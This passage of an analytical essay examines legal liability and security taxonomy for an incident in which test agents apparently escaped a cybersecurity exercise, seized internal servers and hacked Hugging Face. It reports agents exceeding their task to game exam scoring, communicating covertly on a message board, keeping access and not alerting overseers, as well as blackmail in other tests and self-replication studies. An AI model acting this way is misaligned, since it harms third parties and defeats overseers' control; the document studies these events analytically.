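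Under that presumption, the accounting firm would not have to show what the agent was thinking. Access is the obvious consequence of making an administrator account, so a court could treat the access as intended whether the agent acted from a plan or from habit. This works well for compensation but would be harder to justify for a crime, because someone would be imprisoned for an intention that no person had.

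Another possibility is to treat the agent's own words as evidence of intent. Salib (2025), in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, discusses the Anthropic tests in which models threatened to expose an executive's affair. One model wrote that it faced an imminent threat and that its best move was to use the executive's personal situation, then drafted the blackmail message. Salib, also a law professor, says any court would find intent if a human blackmailer had written this.

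He doesn't claim that models have intentions in the full sense, and he notes the doubts about whether a chain of thought reflects what drives a model. He also relies on a comparison that doesn't depend on what the models wrote about their reasons. When the models faced neither a threat of replacement nor a conflict over goals, they almost never blackmailed or leaked secrets, so something about the threat or conflict must have driven their behaviour. This shows that the acts had a purpose, though not that the models understood them as wrong.

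In the July transcripts, too, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. If those agents had been employees, a prosecutor could easily have proved that they knew what they were doing.

Such statements show at most what the agent intended, so using them against a company would require a further rule attributing that intention to the company. Using them this way would also give developers a reason to keep fewer transcripts, or to train models to write less about their plans, and investigators would then lose their best evidence of why an agent acted.

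Salib suggests that lawmakers could eventually place duties directly on AI systems, as they have on corporations. But a court can take a corporation's money, and its managers will change its conduct to avoid losing more. OpenAI's agents had no money, and some were willing to end their own runs to help others, so it isn't clear what penalty would have deterred them.

### Care, risk and defective products

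Even if nobody intended the harm, a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care and this causes a kind of harm it could have foreseen. In a detailed article on this area of law, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of using negligence law to govern the developers of the large models on which AI agents run.

A well-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand. A precaution is reasonable if

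B < P × L

where B is what the precaution costs, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose better isolation for a test would cost an operator $60,000 in delays, and an agent that got out would cause $4 million of damage. If isolation would remove a 2% chance of this, the expected harm is $80,000 and the operator is careless to go without it. If the chance is 1%, the expected harm is only $40,000. The operator may then go without the isolation, and a victim who loses $4 million will get nothing.

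Strict liability makes the operator pay the $4 million in both cases. It also gives the operator a reason to ask whether the test is worth running, since even a careful test may cause damage the operator must pay for. Courts already apply strict liability to certain unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI is ultrahazardous* proposes adding advanced AI to these activities because it creates risks to computer systems that nobody can fully remove. The hosting provider and the user of the model might then each be liable for the whole loss.

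The July intrusions only partly support this proposal. An activity counts as unusually dangerous mainly because it stays dangerous even when people take reasonable care, and OpenAI could have taken much more care. It later estimated that a second model reviewing the agents' actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. The incident is better evidence that OpenAI needed to run the test more carefully than that the test could not be made safe. A stronger argument for strict liability is that a victim such as the accounting firm cannot see the developer's training records, and so has little chance of proving what the developer did wrong.

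Opponents worry that liability without fault would make AI impossible to use. In a forum discussion of the proposal *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, one participant accepts that he should pay the medical bills if his dog bites someone, but thinks it absurd to treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. This is a good objection to charging a developer with hacking whenever its agent hacks, but a much weaker one to making the developer pay for the damage, since he already accepts that he should pay for his dog's bite.

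The European Union has extended its rules on defective products to software, including AI systems. Under its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, an injured person must prove that a defect in the product caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers only products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to bring it into national law.

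If an agent with a trained habit of leaving accounts caused a customer to lose her family photographs, she might have a good claim under the directive. The accounting firm would have none, because only individuals can claim and the rules exclude data used for professional purposes. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face either, even if it had applied in July, because Hugging Face is a company and the model that did most of the damage was an internal one that OpenAI had never put on the market. The European Commission had also proposed separate rules for fault-based AI liability claims, but withdrew them in 2025.

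### What OpenAI had seen before July

Both negligence and the argument from earlier choices depend on what OpenAI could have foreseen. Its agents had been misusing shared systems for two months before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own account shows that its staff saw some of this at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | It has described no response |
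| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were scanning the research network and using Artifactory to pass messages and reach other systems | On-call staff advised that it was not necessary to stop the run |
| July 5 | After the outage, responders found the unauthorised account and signs that agents had administrator-level control of Artifactory | It took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew of |
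| July 7 | No new finding | It resumed its cybersecurity tests |

There was also a published warning in *ExploitGym*, the May 11 paper that introduced the test and had OpenAI researchers among its authors. According to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's experiments, but only 120 counted. The other 90, more than four in ten, broke the terms of the task because GPT-5.5 had used a flaw other than the assigned one. But finding another way into a practice target is very different from attacking a real company.

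In their August letter, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI it was "on notice of the risks" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The letter relies on press reports of an agent that had left instructions for escaping OpenAI's controls, earlier tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected, and employees who struggled to keep up with the data the tests produced.

OpenAI calls the incident a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, long-running models and messages between agents. It accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but only with hindsight. It also says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or how much the agents were communicating.

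The hindsight argument has some force for May, when only one team had seen the behaviour and no outside company had reported any harm. It is weaker for June 27, because by then the responders knew that agents were using a package store to reach other systems. It is weaker still for July 7, when OpenAI restarted the same kind of test with models that had just shown they would look for weaknesses like the one it had found. OpenAI had sensibly repaired that weakness and reported it to Artifactory's maker, but by the next day agents had begun to exploit a different one.

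Negligence generally requires a company to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact route to it. OpenAI needed to foresee only that agents which had already taken over an internal server might use it to reach computers outside, not that they would attack Hugging Face. This seems a strong argument for negligence but a weaker one for recklessness, which usually requires someone to have recognised the risk and ignored it. The on-call staff might have misjudged what they were looking at, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew an attack on another company would follow.

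### A badly run tool

Some observers think these facts make the case an ordinary one. Cohen and colleagues report the view that the incident was "human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to switch the safeguards off. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* quotes the data-protection lawyer Ilia Kolochenko, who says that "AI did it" is not a legal excuse and that whoever runs the tool will probably be fully liable. On this view, nobody needs a theory of machine intentions to assign responsibility, because a company ran dangerous equipment close to other people's property and carried on after an alarm went off.

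This account of July is persuasive, largely because OpenAI was both developer and operator. It had trained the models, chosen the tasks, removed the safeguards and received the alerts, so nobody else shared the responsibility. Whether the agents acted from a plan or a habit makes little difference to this argument, because OpenAI could have stopped them either way.

Always holding the operator fully liable works less well when the operator is just someone using a commercial agent. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. The user had made a harmless request and had no training records or security team to warn him. Under this rule he would pay, and Kolochenko warns that suing the vendor afterwards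 rarely works because its contract will contain disclaimers. A fairer rule would put more of the cost on the developer, which is much better placed to know how its agents behave when they can't complete a task.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and a shutdown bill

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff to test these theories, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. A nonprofit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), filed the first major suit against OpenAI on September 29, 2026. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents", as Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. It wants the court to prevent a repeat of the hack, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*.

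Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED, describes how the nonprofit, LASST, combines two California laws in its suit. One is the state's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes such access. The other, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

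The January law rules out the simplest version of the responsibility gap as a defence, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is presumably why it stresses what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the claim as a failure to rein in hundreds of agents that OpenAI knew were out of control. The warnings of June 27 and July 5 show that OpenAI knew its agents had broken into its own systems. LASST will have to persuade the court that this amounts to knowingly causing access to someone else's systems.

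State officials have mostly relied on other laws. Alabama issued a subpoena on August 20, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) said it would examine whether OpenAI had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer protection laws. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the subpoena cites no federal law, and that one of its 16 requests is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about a model test. Consumer protection law avoids the problem of intent to hack, because it concerns how a company treats and informs the public. But it fits the events less naturally, because the harm was to other companies' systems rather than to OpenAI's customers.

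California's attorney general announced an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in early October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. Delaware then opened its own investigation, a year after its officials had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On November 16, Farrell (2026) reported a lawsuit in California over the incident in *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California*.

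Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, tells the attorney general to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to get into computers illegally. The order does not change what prosecutors have to prove, so the missing intent remains a problem. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, along with the risks they considered, because this record can help defend them against a charge of recklessness. It could also hurt a company that wrote down a serious risk and then did little about it.

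British law has a similar difficulty. In *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system capable of serious harm should itself be an offence. Such an offence would concern a person's decision to release the system, so it would not require human intent behind the agent's later actions.

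The most direct response in Congress is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, to report serious incidents and to preserve the evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown and would set penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. An operator that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

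The kill switch bill introduced by Reps. Lieu and Moran would not settle who pays for an intrusion, but it would make it harder for a developer to say it had no means of stopping one. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face. But according to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI had not released the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, which began in a structured test. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but in late November it was still in committee.

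The exclusion for testing makes sense when a model misbehaves inside a sealed laboratory, where the developer wants to see what it will do. It makes much less sense once the agents have reached another company's servers. Lawmakers could keep the exclusion for sealed tests and end it as soon as an agent gets out. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reports that no law now in force requires developers to disclose such escapes to the public.

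## Does the division into propagation, persistence and payload still fit?

People who report an agent's escape usually describe it in terms taken from the study of malware. Propagation, persistence and payload are convenient names for the parts of a program like Flame. An agent has no such parts, so the names can apply only to what it does. Whether they fit depends on whether an analyst uses them to describe a mechanism, a result or somebody's reason for acting.

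### What existing schemes classify by

*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) sorts worms by how they find new targets, how their code travels, what starts the code running on arrival, what else they carry, and who might release them and why. The first three concern propagation, and the taxonomy describes them as mechanisms. The payload is any code other than the propagation routines, and it serves "the author's goal".

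This taxonomy has no class for persistence. Some of what analysts now call persistence appears under activation, which includes worms that start when a machine restarts or a user logs in. Payload covers other examples, such as code that fetches updates for the worm or a threat to wreck the machine if anyone tries to remove it. Weaver and colleagues included attackers' motives because worms are "ultimately written by humans", and the easiest defence is sometimes to remove the reason for writing them.

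MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue groups attackers' actions by purpose. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains that a tactic is why an attacker does something and a technique is how. Persistence is a tactic, and creating an account is one technique for achieving it. The catalogue opened to the public in 2015 with nine tactics. MITRE now lists 15 and describes each as something "the adversary is trying to" do. The closest to propagation is Lateral Movement, moving through the victim's systems. A payload's actions might fall under Collection, Exfiltration (stealing data) or Impact (disrupting or destroying systems and data).

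In ATT&CK, an act's label can depend on its purpose. An intruder who deletes files to avoid detection gets a different label from one who deletes them to destroy data. But Strom and colleagues also tag techniques with tactics according to the results each technique can achieve, and they define the Execution tactic by what its techniques "result in". Someone compiling a general catalogue can't know what each intruder wanted, so the tactics often describe typical effects.

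RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, instead divides autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, getting them running on other computers, and persisting there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 families of tasks, given ten attempts at each. But RepliBench scored these tasks separately. A review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), counts the results as weak evidence against the ability to replicate, and describes a substantial gap between completing the parts and completing the whole process under realistic conditions.

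Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested a longer sequence, from breaking into a machine to running a working copy of a model there. They instructed the models to do this, and the targets had one easy weakness and no defences. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. In the 36 runs where Claude Opus 4.6 didn't refuse, it produced a working copy 29 times. Taking over a machine and installing a model on it are therefore separate abilities, though people might call either one propagation. The Claude agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Chinese model, Qwen3.5, instead of copying themselves.

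### Code, effect and purpose

Flame's start-up entry is a piece of code that restarts Flame, as its makers intended. "Persistence" could refer to the code, its effect or its makers' purpose, and it makes little practical difference which one an analyst means.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thing's function depends on its history or on what it does now. Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X being there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but we have hearts because they pump. Ruth Millikan developed a related view in 1984, on which a heart's function is whatever earlier hearts did that helped them get reproduced. Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to some ability of a larger system. On his view, the thumping noise can have a function too, if we are studying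 how doctors detect heart disease.

Flame's start-up entry has the same function on all these views, but the views disagree about some other malware. The mail worm SirCam attached random files from infected computers to the messages it sent, and Weaver and colleagues call the result inadvertent espionage. On Cummins's view, someone studying how a company's secrets leaked could say that the attachments' function was to leak them. Wright would deny this, because leaking secrets wasn't why the attachments were there.

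Persistence can also come from a fault. *Strategies of Computer Worms*, a textbook chapter, describes the life-cycle manager, a component that some worm writers include to stop a worm after a set time. One version of the Welchia worm shut itself down in early 2004, but many other worms never stop because this component has bugs. In other cases, someone other than the original author deliberately altered a worm to make it run forever.

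Millikan's account is useful where there is no maker. Nobody designed the Dzt.B virus, but its macro came from a line of macros that survived by copying themselves, so copying is still its function. Training may give an agent's habits functions in a similar way. If attempts that left spare accounts earned more reward because of the accounts, training selected the habit for that effect, even if no agent thought about it. If the habit only happened to accompany success, it has no function in this sense, though people can still get in through the accounts it leaves.

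Christopher Boorse's 1976 objection to Wright is also a warning for investigators that something can be very good at staying on a system without being there for that purpose. Boorse imagined a scientist who notices a leak in a gas hose but passes out from the gas before he can mend it. The leak continues because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because of the leak, so releasing gas seems to meet Wright's definition of a function, even though the leak is just a fault. Similarly, a leftover process might overload the monitoring software that would have revealed it. The process would survive because of what it does, although nobody planned this and no training selected it.

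### Why the labels are still useful

Defenders can often respond to an effect without knowing its cause. A hidden administrator account lets an intruder return whether a spy, a worm or an AI agent created it, and in each case the first job is to close the account.

The security company Elastic took this approach to the Hugging Face intrusion. It used public accounts of the attack to match the agents' actions to ATT&CK and to its existing detection rules. It lists six tactics: getting in, running code, gaining higher permissions, stealing credentials, moving between systems and controlling captured machines. Elastic calls the route familiar and says its rules already cover these kinds of behaviour.

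It also advises customers to watch for outcomes, such as a program collecting credentials or contacting an unusual destination, even when the program is an approved AI agent. This is sensible because OpenAI's agents were approved programs too, and a rule allowing everything an approved agent did would not have caught the problem.

Elastic did this matching after the intrusion, sells the rules it recommends, and does not claim that they cover everything the agents tried. Its work is good evidence that the old categories can describe most of the intrusion, but not that the rules would have stopped it.

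The same approach should help with models that copy themselves. Air and colleagues point out that copying a model leaves visible signs, including large file transfers (about 119 GB for the biggest model they copied) and new software for running it. Those signs are less useful at AI companies, where staff move and run large models every day.

### Where the labels break down

The case also does not fit neatly into the standard diagram that Elastic's analysis uses, which has one place for the adversary and another for the victim. Elastic enters OpenAI's models as the adversary. It also lists OpenAI as a victim, because the agents broke into the company's infrastructure too. Both entries are defensible, but together they make OpenAI look like a bystander, even though it set the test and ran the agents.

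Elastic's six tactics don't include Persistence or Impact, although the agents kept control of Hugging Face's machines for many hours. Elastic may have chosen the stages that its rules cover best. But the agents' control script could reasonably fit under several tactics, because it gave them continuing access, carried their commands, and helped them reach other systems. ATT&CK allows several tags for one technique, so this overlap makes the classification less tidy but doesn't invalidate it.

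A bigger problem is that defenders can no longer use the label to identify what to remove. If an analyst removes Flame's persistence code, Flame loses that way of surviving a restart. If defenders delete a script that an agent wrote, the model can write another or find a different way to keep its access. The model has no part specifically for that script, whereas Flame has code specifically for its start-up entry.

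"Payload" fits worst, because it refers to what the attacker wanted. Flame's makers wanted information, and losing that information was also the harm to the victims. OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how an exam was marked. The steps they took along the way, including stealing credentials, private data and source code, harmed Hugging Face. An analyst who assumed that the most damaging act was the purpose of the intrusion would have been wrong. The agents' ultimate aim was to pass the exam, and no software on Hugging Face's machines did that.

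For an agent that copies itself, propagation and persistence may also be the same thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists copying a model to new hardware among the abilities that would help an AI system continue despite attempts to shut it down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes "replication-persistent" agents, which treat any one machine as disposable. They last if

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

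where λ_spawn is the rate at which copies make new copies and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders remove them. Suppose each copy makes one new copy a day on average, and defenders remove each copy after an average of two days, which is a rate of 0.5 a day. If both rates stay constant, ten copies will become about 330 in a week:

10 × e^((1 − 0.5) × 7) ≈ 331

If defenders instead remove each copy after half a day on average, the removal rate is 2 a day and the population will almost certainly die out within the week. Whether a single copy can survive a restart makes little difference in either case.

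Air and colleagues showed that such a chain can work under easy conditions. From one prompt, a small Qwen model made three successive copies on machines in three other countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each agent passed on the prompt along with the weights, so the next copy had the same goal. But the researchers had supplied the target machines, each with suitable hardware and a weakness to exploit. Air and colleagues think finding such machines would probably be the main obstacle outside the laboratory, and this difficulty would lower λ_spawn.

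### Access that returned without a program

On July 19, agents regained access to OpenAI's systems without any agent having copied itself. Earlier agents had left secret key material, and code for using it, in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Agents in a separate test run found the material and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI says they did not need to maintain an implant, a program of their own that stayed on the target. Their new access also gave them control of some of OpenAI's cloud systems, where they made changes that may have exposed part of its research infrastructure to the internet.

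These agents ran on a different model from the one that did most of the damage earlier in July. The earlier access had lasted because the key material still worked and another agent could find it.

OpenAI had not yet discovered that agents had taken over its rebuilt Artifactory server, so its staff had not tried to remove them. The episode is good evidence that access can outlast the agents that obtained it, but much weaker evidence about how well such access would withstand a determined effort to remove it.

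On Cummins's view, the key material's function in this episode was to restore access, whereas on Wright's it depends on why the earlier agents left the material there. They might have been storing it for themselves or sharing it with others, or they might have just failed to clean up. The later agents' reasons are also uncertain, because METR saw no transcripts from that run.

"Persistence" still describes what happened to OpenAI's system, which remained open to anyone who found the key material, but it does not describe the agents well, since no agent or program had to persist.

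### Recording effect and origin separately

Analysts could keep the useful part of the old vocabulary by recording each act's effect and origin separately. Under effect, "propagation" would mean only that control had reached another machine. "Persistence" would mean that access could outlast a particular event, which analysts would name, such as a restart, a clean-up or the end of an agent's run. They would replace "payload" with a description of the harm to the victim. Under origin, they would record any intent behind the act and its cause, such as written code, an order or an agent's own plan.

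The origin entry would also need a level of confidence, as three acts from earlier cases show:

| Act | Effect | Origin | Confidence in the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame creates the "HelpAssistant" account | A login that helps Flame take over more machines on the network | Code that people wrote to do this | High, because the code itself shows it |
| Agents install a control script at Hugging Face | Control of more machines, lasting beyond a single command | The agents' own plan, mostly to find clues about scoring | Fairly high for the plan, low for why training led to it |
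| An agent creates a lasting account on Artifactory | Access that could outlast the agent's run | An agent's action during a test, for reasons that remain unclear | High that an agent did it, low for why |

Flame's account and the Artifactory account look very similar in the effect column, so under the old scheme an analyst would probably call both persistence. The origin column keeps the analyst from assuming that the Artifactory account was part of a plan to stay.

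ATT&CK could adopt this with fairly small changes. It already has separate records for techniques, the groups that use them and the software involved. MITRE would have to word its tactics as results, as Strom and colleagues did with Execution, and allow for an agent that nobody sent to attack. ATT&CK's groups are mostly known attackers, and it defines malware as software intended for malicious use, so neither description fits OpenAI's agents.

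### What the two entries improve

Clean-up benefits mainly from an effect entry that lists everything that could restore access. If an entry for the July 19 episode listed only an administrator account, a responder might delete the account without replacing the key material that could produce another. OpenAI removed the accounts it found and also began rebuilding the affected systems, which was safer. Origin affects what else responders must stop. If an agent wrote a script as part of a plan, they also need to end the agent's run and check whether it left instructions for others.

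Origin matters more for prediction. Flame will try the same login name on the next machine because that name is in its code, so defenders can search for it. An agent with a plan may try something different next time, so defenders will learn more by asking what the agent still needs to complete its task.

Suppose an operator finds 20 unexplained accounts after 1,000 runs, and 200 of those runs had impossible tasks. The accounts could have arisen in either of two ways:

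| | Accounts from the 200 impossible tasks | Accounts from the other 800 | Expected accounts after repairing the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents make accounts only to get round an impossible task, in 10% of such runs | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Agents make accounts from habit, in 2% of all runs | 4 | 16 | 20 |

A register that recorded only effects would show 20 accounts in both cases. If it also linked each account to the task, the operator could see which explanation fits and whether repairing the tasks is likely to help. The comparison should use runs of similar length, so that extra time alone can't explain a difference.

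Retraining is the closest an agent's developer can come to removing a module. It can change how a model behaves in every later run, which no one can do for copies of Flame already in circulation. But the developer has to know what to change. One model may need to learn to stop when a task is impossible, and another may need to learn not to use credentials it happens to find.

The July 19 episode also shows a limit of retraining. Even if OpenAI had retrained the model whose agents left the key material, a different model could still have found and used it. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped training and running the main model and the models derived from it, which was a reasonable precaution but would not have made the old key safe.

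### When nobody knows the origin

The victim of an intrusion often can't fill in the second entry. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on July 16, it knew a lot about what the agents had done but not whose they were or what their goal was. It would have been right to write "unknown" and shut them out, because waiting for an explanation would have helped only the intruder.

Unknown origins also make statistics hard to interpret. A government agency might collect 100 cases of unauthorised footholds, trace 30 to human attackers or their malware and 20 to agents acting unasked, and be unable to explain the other 50. The true share due to agents could then be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Leaving out the unexplained cases would give 40%, but this is reliable only if they resemble the rest. They may well differ, because an AI company with transcripts can often identify its own agents, while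 a careful human attacker may never be found.

Even investigators with transcripts can struggle to tell one purpose from another. METR used an AI model to sort the agents' messages by project, but the model distinguished attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs so unreliably that METR combined the two. An origin entry should therefore use broad categories unless good evidence supports finer ones.

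People will also have reasons to misreport the origin. A company might rather blame an unforeseen habit of its agent than an employee's reckless order. A criminal might try to make an attack look like an agent's accident. Elastic lists several signs of an autonomous agent, including pointless repetition and the names of AI tests in its searches, but a person could fake both. Elastic recommends using such signs only as context. An origin entry should name the evidence behind it so that a later investigator can check and correct it.
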